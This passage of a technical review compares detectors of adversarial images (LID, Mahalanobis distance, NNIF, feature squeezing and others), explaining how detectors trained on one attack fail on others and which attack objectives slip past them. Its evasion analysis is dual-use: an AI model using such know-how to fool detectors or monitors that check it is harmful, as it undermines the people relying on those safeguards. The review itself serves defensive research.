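Ma and colleagues assume that clean images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attack that can alter every pixel will probably push the image off this surface, to a place where its neighbours belong to several classes. The detector measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer, using random batches of 100 clean images. This produced 26 numbers per image for their CIFAR-10 network. The attacked images stood out only in the fully connected layers near the end.

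The argument is weaker for JSMA, which alters only a few pixels. LID should also miss an attack that moves the image into the middle of the wrong class's cluster, where its neighbours would be normally spaced. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective when the attacker had made the examples using a different network, a failure that this reasoning does not predict.

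### Mahalanobis distance

A new image's features can be unusual because they are far from the average or because they form a rare combination. Mahalanobis distance accounts for both. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the mean μ꜀ of each class's features from clean training images. They also calculate one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Written so that a high score is suspicious, the formula is:

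s(x) = min꜀ (f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

Here f(x) is the image's list of features, and the minimum picks out the nearest class. This is a squared distance, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses its square root to screen prompts to language models.

Suppose a layer has only two features. Cats average (5, 5) and dogs average (9, 5). Each feature has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For an image that differs from a class mean by a in the first feature and b in the second, the formula becomes (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

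| Image's features | Difference from cat mean | Straight-line distance from cat mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance: cats | Squared Mahalanobis distance: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.4 | 40 |
| (6, 4) | (1, −1) | 1.4 | 10 | 14.4 |

Both images are nearest to the cats, so their scores are 4.4 and 10. In a straight line, the second image is half as far from the cat mean as the first, but its score is more than twice as high because one feature has risen while the other has fallen. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, about 5% of clean cats are more than 6 from the cat mean on this squared scale. A threshold of 6 would flag the second image and pass the first.

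Before scoring an image, Lee and colleagues change it slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, much like FGSM in reverse. They report that this can separate normal images from abnormal ones more clearly. They also measure the distance at several layers, since early layers sometimes work better than the last one.

A classifier can be highly confident about an image that lies far from all its training data, and Lee and colleagues give this as a reason to measure distance instead of confidence. Mahalanobis distance should therefore work well against PGD and BIM, which produce images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, as long as those images lie far from every class. DeepFool and low-confidence CW should be harder to detect, at least in the early layers, where a tiny change to the pixels may barely change the features.

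### Nearest neighbours and influence

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) compare the training images whose features are most like the input's with the training images that did most to support the classifier's answer. For a clean image, the two sets should largely overlap. After an attack, the training images that support the wrong answer may have features very different from the input's.

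To find the supporting images, their detector, NNIF, uses an influence function:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence function estimates how the loss L on input x would change if training image z had counted slightly more during training. It uses the gradients of L with respect to the network's weights, and the matrix H of L's second derivatives. NNIF selects the most helpful and most harmful training images, then records how far each one is from the input and where it ranks among the input's neighbours.

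The distances to the helpful images may provide most of the useful information in these measurements. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with DeepFool, they gave an AUROC of 99.79% on their own, compared with 99.82% for all the measurements together. The influence calculation is slow, so Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of their 49,000 training images for each test image.

NNIF should fail if an attack places the image among the same training images that support its wrong answer. An attacker could aim for this directly. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a "feature adversary" attack, which minimises the distance between features in the network's internal layers instead of targeting its final output. If it gave an attacked image of a dog the features of a typical cat, the image would have plenty of cat neighbours, an ordinary LID and a small Mahalanobis distance. Every detector that relies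 on hidden features should struggle with such an attack, although one that covers several layers might find a discrepancy in a layer the attacker didn't match.

### Pixel statistics and feature attributions

The natural scene statistics (NSS) detector uses only the image's pixels, not the classifier. It subtracts the local average from each pixel and divides by the local contrast. The resulting values tend to follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution in natural photographs, and manipulating the image can distort it. The detector fits curves to this distribution and uses their parameters as its measurements. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, its developers trained it on clean images and PGD examples.

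NSS should work best on attacks that add noise across the whole image, such as FGSM and PGD. It should have trouble with the small changes CW makes and with rotation, which adds hardly any noise. A small patch might also go undetected, because most of the image still has normal statistics. Because the detector doesn't use the classifier's answer, it may flag a grainy but harmless photograph.

ML-LOO, short for multi-layer leave-one-out, measures how much the classifier's answer depends on each pixel. It blanks out one pixel at a time and records the change in the predicted class's probability:

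φᵢ(x) = g꜀(x) − g꜀(x without pixel i)

The detector then measures the spread of these values, for example by their standard deviation. The spread should be larger for an attacked image than for a clean one, assuming that the model's answer depends more unevenly on the attacked image's pixels. The detector repeats this measurement for units in the hidden layers.

Long runs of PGD can produce very confident wrong answers, which should weaken the part of ML-LOO that uses probabilities. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.9999, blanking out one pixel may barely change it, so the changes across pixels and their spread are both close to zero. The hidden-layer measurements could still work, because they don't depend on the output probability.

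### What the attacked examples decide

Several of these designs take their basic measurement from clean data, but most of them are still supervised because of how they compute the final score. They produce several measurements and usually combine them with logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight and adds them up. Developers fit those weights to both clean and attacked inputs.

| Detector | Fitted on clean inputs | Chosen or fitted with attacked inputs |
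|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Threshold | The best combination of squeezers |
| MagNet | Autoencoder and threshold | Nothing |
| KD-BU | Density of each class | Weights for density and uncertainty |
| LID | Nothing; clean images serve as the neighbours | Weight for each layer; number of neighbours |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and covariance | Weight for each layer; size of the added change |
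| NSS | Nothing separately | The classifier that reads the statistics |
| NNIF | Nothing; clean training images serve as the neighbours | Weights; number of influential images |
| ML-LOO | Nothing separately | Weights for the spread measurements |

Feature squeezing has no weights to fit and sets its threshold using only clean images. However, the main results of Xu and colleagues are for the combination of squeezers that worked best on their attacks. Ma and colleagues chose the number of neighbours for LID by its average performance across all five of their attacks, so a LID detector whose weights were fitted only on FGSM examples might still have benefited from the other four attacks.

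Ma and colleagues, like Feinman and colleagues, added images with random noise to the clean examples in the training data and matched the amount of noise to the size of the attack's changes. A detector that had merely learned to flag noise would have wrongly flagged these images.

A detector's weights can make it miss an attack even when the attack strongly changes its measurements. Suppose the training attack raises dropout uncertainty, so the regression gives uncertainty a positive weight. An attack that makes the wrong answer unusually steady lowers the uncertainty, so the detector rates the attacked image as safer than a clean one. Ma and colleagues suggest this explanation for the failure of an uncertainty detector they trained on FGSM and tested on BIM run well past the decision boundary. Weights can also favour the wrong measurement. Cohen and colleagues found that distances to helpful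 training images were more useful against DeepFool than against CW, while distances to harmful ones were more useful against CW.

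## Training on one image attack and testing on another

In most cross-attack experiments on images, researchers generate adversarial examples with one attack, usually FGSM because it takes only a single step, and train a detector to distinguish them from clean images. They then test the detector on other attacks without retraining it. If it has learned something general about attacked images, its scores should not drop much.

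### Four detectors in reverse order

The clearest reversal comes from Cohen and colleagues. They compared their own detector, NNIF, with LID, Mahalanobis distance and DkNN, a detector they adapted from earlier work that uses the labels of an image's nearest neighbours among the training images. They trained all four on FGSM, using only the classifier's last hidden layer. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in percent:

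| Detector | FGSM (seen) | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.8 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 68.9 |
| LID | 90.1 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 97.7 | 90.3 | 82.5 |
| DkNN | 87.8 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| NNIF | 87.8 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.9 | 87.0 |

The ranking of the detectors reverses completely from FGSM to EAD. Part of that is luck, since DkNN beats NNIF by only 0.06 points on FGSM and beats LID by only 0.8 on EAD. But Mahalanobis goes from nine points ahead of NNIF to eighteen points behind it, which is hard to explain by chance. The complete reversal doesn't recur on the other two datasets. On house numbers, Mahalanobis drops from first to third. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, DkNN leads on FGSM and NNIF leads on EAD, but LID comes last on both.

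The FGSM and EAD columns differ both in the attack and in whether the detector has trained on it. Cohen and colleagues also trained each detector on EAD, which lets us separate the two effects. With EAD training, NNIF still comes first on EAD, at 88.1%, so its rise from last place on FGSM to first on EAD has little to do with transfer. It is relatively good at detecting EAD and relatively poor at detecting FGSM. Mahalanobis, however, scores 85.3% and comes second with EAD training, so most of its drop to 68.9% comes from having trained on a different attack.

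The paper's tables suggest what went wrong, though Cohen and colleagues don't give this explanation. With one layer, the Mahalanobis detector has one number per image, so logistic regression can only keep or reverse the order of the images. But the order can also change with the size of the small change that the detector makes to every image before scoring it. Cohen and colleagues tuned this size for each attack. The best value was 0.0002 for both FGSM and JSMA, and the detector's AUROC on JSMA is 98.95% whichever of the two it trained on. For EAD the best value was twenty times smaller. So the detector that fails on EAD seems to have a usable measurement but a badly chosen value for this one setting.

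They also repeated the test with measurements from every layer. This made NNIF almost perfect on the attack it had trained on and much worse on the rest:

| NNIF on CIFAR-10 | FGSM (seen) | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 87.8 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.9 | 87.0 |
| All layers | 99.96 | 92.8 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 81.7 | 70.0 |

LID and Mahalanobis also improved on FGSM and got worse on all five unseen attacks. DkNN, which still used only the last layer, now came last on FGSM and first on DeepFool, CW and EAD. One would expect this if the extra measurements let the detectors fit features specific to FGSM. CIFAR-100 is a partial exception, because the extra layers also improved NNIF on JSMA and PGD there. The paper's main results for seen attacks use all layers, while those for unseen attacks use only the last one, so no single version of NNIF achieved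 both.

### A good detector that ranks images backwards

Long, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a different classifier, VGG19. Besides training detectors on FGSM, they trained them on each test attack, which shows how much each detector lost in transfer. Again the figures are AUROCs in percent:

| Detector | PGD, trained on PGD | PGD, trained on FGSM | CW, trained on CW | CW, trained on FGSM |
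|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD-BU | 97.9 | 2.7 | 92.4 | 85.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 29.8 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| LID | 94.8 | 82.7 | 92.2 | 87.6 |
| Feature squeezing | 97.7 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 90.5 |

KD-BU, the detector that combines density with uncertainty, scores 2.7% on PGD after training on FGSM. Its measurements still separate PGD images from clean ones well, but the weights it learned from FGSM rank the two groups in the wrong order, plausibly because PGD makes the classifier's wrong answers unusually steady.

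This result counts against the idea that detectors transfer to similar attacks and fail on different ones. PGD is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps, yet KD-BU did worse on it than on any other attack. It did nearly as badly on AutoAttack (7.0%), which consists largely of PGD variants. DeepFool uses a quite different search method, but KD-BU's AUROC on it was 85.1% whether it trained on DeepFool or on FGSM. Two attacks with similar formulas can have opposite effects on the measurements a detector uses.

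The ranking of detectors also changes with the attack in this test. KD-BU beats LID by 16 points on DeepFool and loses to it by 80 on PGD. Feature squeezing, which has very little to fit, did worse than LID on FGSM itself (79.6% to 96.1%) but had the best average of the seven older methods on unseen attacks, 91.1%. Long and colleagues wrote that five competing detectors had AUROCs below 0.5 in this test. In their table, each of the five falls below 0.5 on at least one attack, but their averages range from 0.54 to 0.73.

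DSS, the new detector in that paper, erases a small share of an image's pixels, has a neural network fill in the gaps, and repeats this several times. It then measures how much the pixels and the classifier's raw scores have changed. The pixel changes were better for detecting FGSM, while the raw-score changes were better for detecting the other attacks. When Long and colleagues trained on FGSM and tested on DeepFool, the raw-score measurements alone gave an AUROC of 88.5%. Adding the pixel measurements, which had helped on FGSM, lowered it to 75.3%. NNIF's extra layers also helped on the training attack but hurt on an unseen one.

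### Reversals without a change of training attack

The ranking of detectors can change from one attack to another even when each detector is trained on the attack it is tested on, so training does not explain all of these results.

Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, built a detector from two classifiers: an ordinary one, and one trained on images whose pixels they had shuffled within small blocks according to a secret key. An attack on the ordinary classifier should have less effect on the other, so a disagreement between their raw scores suggests an attack. They compared this with the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, and trained both on the test attack each time. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

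| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.4 | 98.3 | 72.7 | 92.1 |
| Two classifiers | 80.5 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

Mahalanobis distance performs much better on FGSM and worse on the other three attacks. Osakabe and colleagues point out that FGSM was a weak attack in this experiment. The ordinary classifier still got 55.7% of the FGSM images right, compared with about 10% for the other attacks. When an attack fails, the two classifiers usually still agree, so a detector that looks for disagreement misses it. Mahalanobis distance can detect a change in the features whether or not the classifier's answer changes.

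A second experiment in the same paper shows that an unseen attack can be easier to detect than a seen one. After both detectors were trained on CW, the Mahalanobis detector classified 97.1% of images correctly when tested on FGSM but only 59.8% when tested on CW, where half the images were clean and guessing would give 50%. The two-classifier detector kept its accuracy on JSMA (94.0%) but fell to 55.3% on FGSM.

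Detectors that never train on attacked images provide a clearer test. In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) fitted their detector to clean images only, using 45 measurements they call HEAD features.

Of these, 32 describe the image's position along the directions in which clean images vary least. The reasoning is simple. If clean images have a variance of λ along some direction, and an attack makes a change Δx to the image, the variance along that direction can grow by a factor of at most about

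1 + ‖Δx‖² / λ

Suppose ‖Δx‖² is 1. Along a direction where clean images have a variance of 100, the factor is at most 1.01, and the attack is invisible. Along a direction where their variance is 0.01, the factor can reach 101. Cheng and colleagues found that adversarial changes came much closer to this limit than random noise did.

The other 13 measurements describe how sharply the classifier's loss curves around the image, at the input and at 12 layers. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, describes this curvature fully, but for a CIFAR-10 image it has about 9.4 million entries. Cheng and colleagues use a faster approximation and add up the absolute values to get one number per layer.

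They tested these features on eight attacks, including SparseFool, which changes a few pixels, and OnePixel, which changes one. The last column shows Mahalanobis features, also fitted without attacked images, as scored by a one-class support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary around normal data. The figures are AUROCs in percent:

| Test attack | HEAD, CIFAR-10 | HEAD, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 |
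|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 99.9 | 70.8 |
| FGSM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 71.9 |
| BIM | 100.0 | 99.8 | 70.9 |
| CW | 94.3 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| DeepFool | 84.6 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| SparseFool | 98.6 | 90.1 | 77.2 |
| OnePixel | 82.5 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| AutoAttack | 98.9 | 90.8 | 91.6 |

The training is "attack-agnostic", but performance still depends heavily on the attack. HEAD is nearly perfect on the three attacks that change almost every pixel up to a fixed limit, and weakest on DeepFool and OnePixel. The DeepFool result fits the formula, since a small ‖Δx‖ adds little variance to detect. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis trails HEAD by 29 points on PGD but leads it by eight on DeepFool. Neither detector was trained on an attack, so neither could have overfitted to one.

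Even the final scoring step can change the order. On CIFAR-10, replacing the support vector machine with a density estimate raised the Mahalanobis features' AUROC on FGSM from 78.7% to 88.7% and lowered it on DeepFool from 85.2% to 60.3%. (Cheng and colleagues tried many such settings and reported the best performance, so attacked images may have influenced the choice of settings even though they played no part in the fitting.)

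### The lost-variance explanation

Mismatched training still lowers accuracy a lot in some cases, most starkly for the natural scene statistics (NSS) detector. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, trained it on the fast gradient method, the family to which FGSM belongs, and measured accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 it scored 93.9% on BIM and 92.1% on a variant of PGD, but 51.4% on DeepFool and 50.8% on CW, about what guessing would give. When they trained it on the same attack they tested it on, it scored 99.8% on DeepFool and 93.9% on CW, so the pixels held plenty of evidence of those attacks that the FGSM-trained version didn't use. The Mahalanobis detector, also trained on the fast gradient method, scored 77% to 80% on all four attacks, which is worse than NSS on BIM and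 the PGD variant, both relatives of FGSM, but better on DeepFool and CW.

To explain a similar pattern elsewhere in their results, Karkar and colleagues suggest that some methods "reduce the variance of features extracted on the seen attack", which harms transfer to unseen attacks but helps with variants of the seen one. As an invented example of how this could work, suppose clean images score at most 1 on some measurement, and a detector sets its boundary midway between 1 and the training attack's lowest score. If the training attack's scores range from 2 to 8, the boundary is 1.5, and the detector catches an unseen attack that scores 2.5. If they range only from 5 to 6, the boundary is 3, and the detector misses that attack. It still catches a close variant of the training attack, which should also score around 5 or 6.

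Karkar and colleagues propose this only for two special ways of training the *classifier* that they had expected to make attacks easier to detect, not for every detector that trains on attacked images. Their own method penalises the classifier for moving images further than necessary from layer to layer, so that clean images follow similar paths through the network. Their transport detector then measures the size and direction of each move to find images that follow unusual paths.

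They compared detectors on an ordinary classifier and on one trained with this penalty. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, after the detectors had trained on the fast gradient method:

| Test attack | Transport: ordinary → penalised | Mahalanobis: ordinary → penalised |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 96.0 → 98.8 | 77.2 → 84.9 |
| PGD variant | 89.3 → 92.8 | 77.3 → 87.9 |
| DeepFool | 91.0 → 75.5 | 80.1 → 81.6 |
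| CW | 93.2 → 75.2 | 79.9 → 81.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 93.0 → 76.8 | 79.7 → 81.5 |

As the explanation predicts, the transport detector improves on the two attacks related to the training attack and loses 15 to 18 points on the others. The Mahalanobis detector also improves most on the two related attacks, but it doesn't get worse on the others.

The results on the other datasets fit this explanation less well. On CIFAR-100, both detectors got worse on the PGD variant when the classifier had the penalty, although they should have improved under this explanation, and the Mahalanobis detector gained more than four points on CW. On Tiny-ImageNet, every change was smaller than two points. More importantly, Karkar and colleagues don't report the variance of any feature, so their results are consistent with lost variance but don't show that it occurred. A direct test would measure the spread of each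 feature under the training attack, with and without the penalty, and check whether the features that narrowed most are the ones that transfer worst.

For now, lost variance is a plausible explanation for one detector's results on CIFAR-10 and a weaker one for its results on CIFAR-100. It doesn't explain the results of the NSS detector, which uses only the pixels and so hardly depends on the classifier's training. It also doesn't fit the results of KD-BU, which failed on the attack most closely related to its training attack but transferred well to distantly related ones.

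### Newer detectors with strong transfer

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 report much better results. How impressive they are depends partly on how different the unseen attacks were.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, built a detector from CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They added a small trainable layer on the image side and a trainable text prompt to tell clean photographs of faces from attacked ones. They trained the detector on each of eight attacks in turn and tested it on all eight. Accuracy on seven of the attacks was at least 97.5%, whichever attack they trained on.

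All eight attacks use the classifier's gradients, though, and most are direct variations on FGSM, such as BIM, PGD, and FGSM with a random start or with momentum. The experiment doesn't include CW, DeepFool or JSMA, or any attack that moves the image or changes only a few pixels, so it can't show how the detector would do on the kinds of attack that defeated the NSS detector. The detector does transfer well within one family of attacks, which KD-BU's result on PGD shows is not guaranteed.

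The scores also drop on the eighth attack, TIPIM, which makes digital "masks" to hide a person's identity from face-recognition systems. After training on FGSM, accuracy on TIPIM was 94.5%, but macro-F1 was 84.4%. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for clean and attacked images, so poor results on the smaller group lower it even when results on the larger group are good. Training on a more similar attack helped in this case. TI-FGSM, like TIPIM, aims for changes that still work when the image shifts slightly, and training on it raised macro-F1 on TIPIM to 96.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested two limits on the size of the changes, 5/255 and 10/255. The FGSM-trained detector's macro-F1 on TIPIM was 84.4% at one limit and 98.8% at the other, apparently the larger.

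Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens, the detector that computes 51 numbers from the image alone, on a more varied set: FGSM, PGD, CW and the ready-made DAmageNet collection. When they trained it on one and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. The lowest accuracy when the training and test attacks matched was 97.8%, so in the worst case the error rate rose from about one image in 45 to about one in seven. This drop is much smaller than the NSS detector's fall to chance, even though both detectors use only the pixels. FeatureLens measures more properties of the image, but it is hard to say whether that explains the difference, because the two papers used different images and attack settings.

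The test by Vashagh and Razavi-Far is probably the most informative of these, because CW and the flow attack both work quite differently from PGD, the attack they trained on. Their detector compares the image with a large set of general text prompts unrelated to the classifier's labels. It records how the matches spread across seven broad categories, how they differ from those of clean images, and how stable they are when the image changes slightly. On CIFAR-10, training on PGD instead of on the test attack lowered its AUROC by only about three points on flow but by nine on CW. On CW, the share of pairs of clean and attacked images that it ranked in the wrong order rose from one in 250 to about one in ten.

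### Perturbation size, failed attacks and tuning

Columns in these tables usually differ in more than the attack used. In the HEAD experiment, Cheng and colleagues let AutoAttack change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 they allowed PGD, FGSM and BIM. Nearly every detector did well on AutoAttack, including some that were close to guessing on PGD. Cheng and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack leaves more traces because it combines several attacks, but the larger pixel changes are a simpler explanation.

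Detection also depends on how many optimisation steps the attack uses. When Long and colleagues gave CW more steps, LID and Mahalanobis got noticeably worse. With few steps, feature squeezing and KD-BU were the weak detectors. A table with a single column for CW therefore shows each detector at only one step count, and their ranking may change at another.

Including failed attacks in a test can also lower a detector's accuracy. Karkar and colleagues included them because they thought a detector should notice any attempted interference. When they trained and tested their transport detector on AutoAttack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 88.9%, yet it caught every example that fooled the classifier and raised false alarms on just 1.9% of clean images. Almost all its errors were missed attacks that had failed to fool the classifier. But failed attacks don't explain the poor performance of the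 FGSM-trained NSS detector, which caught only 8.8% of the *successful* CW examples.

The EAD results that produced the full reversal have a related weakness, because they can't be compared with the other attacks' results on equal terms. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, EAD fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 48% of test images, compared with 79% for FGSM and 94% for CW. If the test includes failed attacks, the classifier still labels about half of the EAD images correctly. If it leaves them out, the EAD images are a more selective set than the CW images.

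Then there is the tuning of rival methods. Every paper that introduces a detector also runs its competitors, and the care taken varies. Cohen and colleagues tuned all four detectors by the same procedure. Karkar and colleagues tried every setting from the original Mahalanobis paper and kept the best. Long and colleagues took their rivals' settings from the original papers or code, which may not suit a different classifier. The Mahalanobis detector appears in all of these studies, so it gives some idea of how much the results can vary. These are its AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in percent, when it had trained on the attack in the test:

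| Experiment | Classifier | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| Long and colleagues | VGG19 | 94.6 | 99.5 | 87.0 |
| Long and colleagues | ResNet50 | 99.4 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Osakabe and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 72.7 |

The results mostly agree to within about five points for FGSM and PGD but differ by almost 24 for CW. The classifiers, attack settings and tuning all vary, and we can't tell from the published figures which is responsible. But the CW gap is slightly larger than the 22.5-point lead over Mahalanobis that Osakabe and colleagues report for their own detector on that attack.

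## Changing only the attacker's objective

Two attacks can differ in how they search, the limit on how they change the image, and what they maximise, so a difference in their results could come from any of these. Granese and colleagues isolated the objective with a test called MEAD, in which the attacker runs the same search four times on each image, with the same perturbation budget, and changes only the quantity to maximise.

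### The four objectives

In these formulas, p stands for the classifier's probabilities for the original image, q for its probabilities for the altered image, and y for the correct class. The numbers are for an invented image with two classes, the first of which is correct.

| Attack objective | Formula | Original (0.90, 0.10) | Tie (0.50, 0.50) | Confident error (0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
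| Cross-entropy | −ln q(y) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| KL divergence | Σ p(c) · ln(p(c) / q(c)) | 0 | 0.37 | 3.82 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 2 · arccos(Σ √(p(c) · q(c))) | 0 | 0.93 | 2.30 |
| Gini impurity | 1 − √(Σ q(c)²) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

PGD normally uses cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit as the probability of the correct class falls. Cutting that probability from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the loss. PGD therefore keeps changing the image to make the model more confident in the wrong class, even after the prediction has flipped. KL divergence and Fisher–Rao distance measure how far the probabilities have moved from their original values, so they are also larger for a confident error than for a tie between classes.

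Gini impurity measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. (The usual version has no square root, but the root doesn't change where the maximum lies.) It peaks when the classes tie and falls beyond that point, so an attacker who maximises it has no reason to push the image past the tie. It also doesn't depend on which class is correct, so the attack fools the classifier only if the image happens to end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

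This makes Gini a weaker objective for attacking the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with the largest L1 budget, PGD fooled the classifier on 95% of images with cross-entropy, 70% with Gini, 62% with KL divergence and 54% with Fisher–Rao distance. The last two may do worse because both have their minimum at the original image, where the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction.

### A toy example with two clouds of points

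Granese and colleagues first tried two of the objectives on 600 points on a plane. Half the points came from a Gaussian distribution centred on (1, 1) and half from one centred on (−1, −1), both with a standard deviation of 1. A small neural network learned to tell the groups apart, and PGD then attacked it. Cross-entropy moved points into the other group's territory, while Gini tended to leave them where the network was least certain. A support vector machine served as the detector, with these accuracies in percent:

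| Detector trained on | Tested on cross-entropy | Tested on Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71 | 62 |
| Gini | 63 | 87 |
| Both | 66.3 | 79.8 |

Swapping the objective lowers the first detector's accuracy by 9 points and the second's by 24. Training on both objectives is a compromise, with accuracy about 5 points lower on cross-entropy and 7 lower on Gini than when training on the test objective alone. Even the detector trained on cross-entropy reaches only 71% accuracy on it, probably because the adversarial inputs it produces land among clean members of the other group.

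The toy example changes the attack's budget as well as its objective, though. To bring the network's accuracy down to 50% with both attacks, Granese and colleagues let the cross-entropy attack move each coordinate by up to 1.2 and the Gini attack by up to 5. That is a big difference, because the distribution centres are only 2 apart in each coordinate. Their image experiments use the same budget for both objectives.

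### Feature squeezing and LID change places

The image experiments used five of the detectors described earlier. The three supervised ones, NSS, KD-BU and LID, trained on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of about 8/255, and feature squeezing and MagNet used only clean images. The L1 results are the easiest to interpret, because PGD was the only attack in that group. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over seven budgets:

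| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Fisher–Rao | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 |
| KD-BU | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 74.3 |
| LID | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 88.9 |
| NSS | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| MagNet | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 50.1 |

Feature squeezing leads LID by 23 points on cross-entropy and trails it by 15 on Gini. This reversal appears at each of the seven budgets, so it isn't a product of averaging. Training can't explain feature squeezing's 19-point drop, because that detector wasn't trained on attacks. The first three columns are almost identical, so the four objectives fall into two kinds in this test. The first three push inputs past the decision boundary, while Gini pushes them toward a tie between classes.

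Feature squeezing had a low result on Gini, even though squeezing should easily undo an attack that stops near the boundary. Its score measures how far the probabilities move when the image is squeezed, and from a tie they can't move very far. If squeezing restores the probabilities (0.90, 0.10), an image that started at (0.50, 0.50) scores 0.8, while one that started at (0.01, 0.99) scores 1.78. The same limit could explain why feature squeezing did better on PGD than on CW in *KoALA*.

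Granese and colleagues suggest instead that unsupervised detectors struggle with Gini because images on the boundary are easy to mistake for clean ones. MagNet doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also unsupervised but does no worse on Gini than on cross-entropy. However, it was only at about 50% on cross-entropy, so it had little room to do worse.

LID's result is closer to what its design would predict, since it should struggle most with images deep in the wrong class.

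The reversal does not hold everywhere. It recurs on CIFAR-10 under L2. Under L∞, where the averages mix several attacks, LID leads on both objectives. On MNIST under L1, LID is about level with feature squeezing on cross-entropy (83.7% versus 83.4%) and ahead on Gini (90.4% versus 83.2%). The MNIST averages also include budgets so small that the attacks fooled the classifier on only 1% or 2% of images.

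In a follow-up experiment, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, trained four identical small networks to detect attacks from the classifier's raw scores, each on PGD examples made with a different objective. The detector trained on examples made with the Gini objective caught 0% of the images attacked by a version of PGD that maximised Fisher–Rao distance. If it had learned to flag near-ties between class scores, it would have missed images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

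### Does distance from the boundary explain it?

Granese and colleagues didn't measure how far past the boundary real images landed, but their tables contain some indirect evidence. When the L2 budget doubled from 1 to 2, AUROC on the Gini attacks changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of the five detectors. On the cross-entropy attacks, AUROC rose from 84.4% to 96.8% for NSS and from 53.7% to 67.2% for MagNet. This would be expected if the Gini search stops when it reaches a near-tie, without using the rest of its budget.

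The attacker's objective affects the size of the change to an image as well as the image's distance from the decision boundary. NSS uses only the pixels, so it can't detect where an image lies relative to the boundary. At an L2 budget of 2, it still scored 17 points higher on attacks using cross-entropy than on those using Gini, presumably because the cross-entropy changes were larger.

Smaller budgets allow a fairer comparison. At an L1 budget of 10, NSS scored almost the same on both objectives (56.9% on cross-entropy and 57.1% on Gini), which suggests that the pixel changes were similar. Even at this budget, feature squeezing scored higher than LID on cross-entropy (88.3% to 62.3%) but lower on Gini (74.8% to 84.3%). Distance from the boundary therefore explains the reversal better than the size of the pixel changes does. The reversal may also have arisen because the two tests cover different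 images, since cross-entropy fooled the classifier on 81% of images at this budget and Gini on only 47%.

In their study of LID, Lu and colleagues varied the distance within a single attack by raising κ, the CW setting that controls how far the wrong class must lead, from 0 to 40. They trained a new LID detector at each setting, so no detector was tested on an unfamiliar attack. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 still fell from 99.1% to 82.9%. Training one detector on all five settings didn't help. Its AUROC was 84.2% at κ = 0 and 82.1% at κ = 40. The pattern was less regular with EAD, the attack that favours changes to fewer pixels. In one version, the AUROC rose from 82.2% at κ = 0 to 92.3% at κ = 10, then fell.

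*SafetyNet* (2017) reports the opposite for a detector that looks for abnormal activation patterns inside the network. The detector caught confident wrong answers more easily, and attacks like DeepFool, which stop just past the boundary, were sometimes hard to catch. So images near the boundary are not consistently harder or easier to detect. For KD-BU, which objective is harder to detect depends on the budget. At an L1 budget of 10, it scored 55.1% on cross-entropy and 72.4% on Gini, but at 40 it scored 93.5% and 77.0%.

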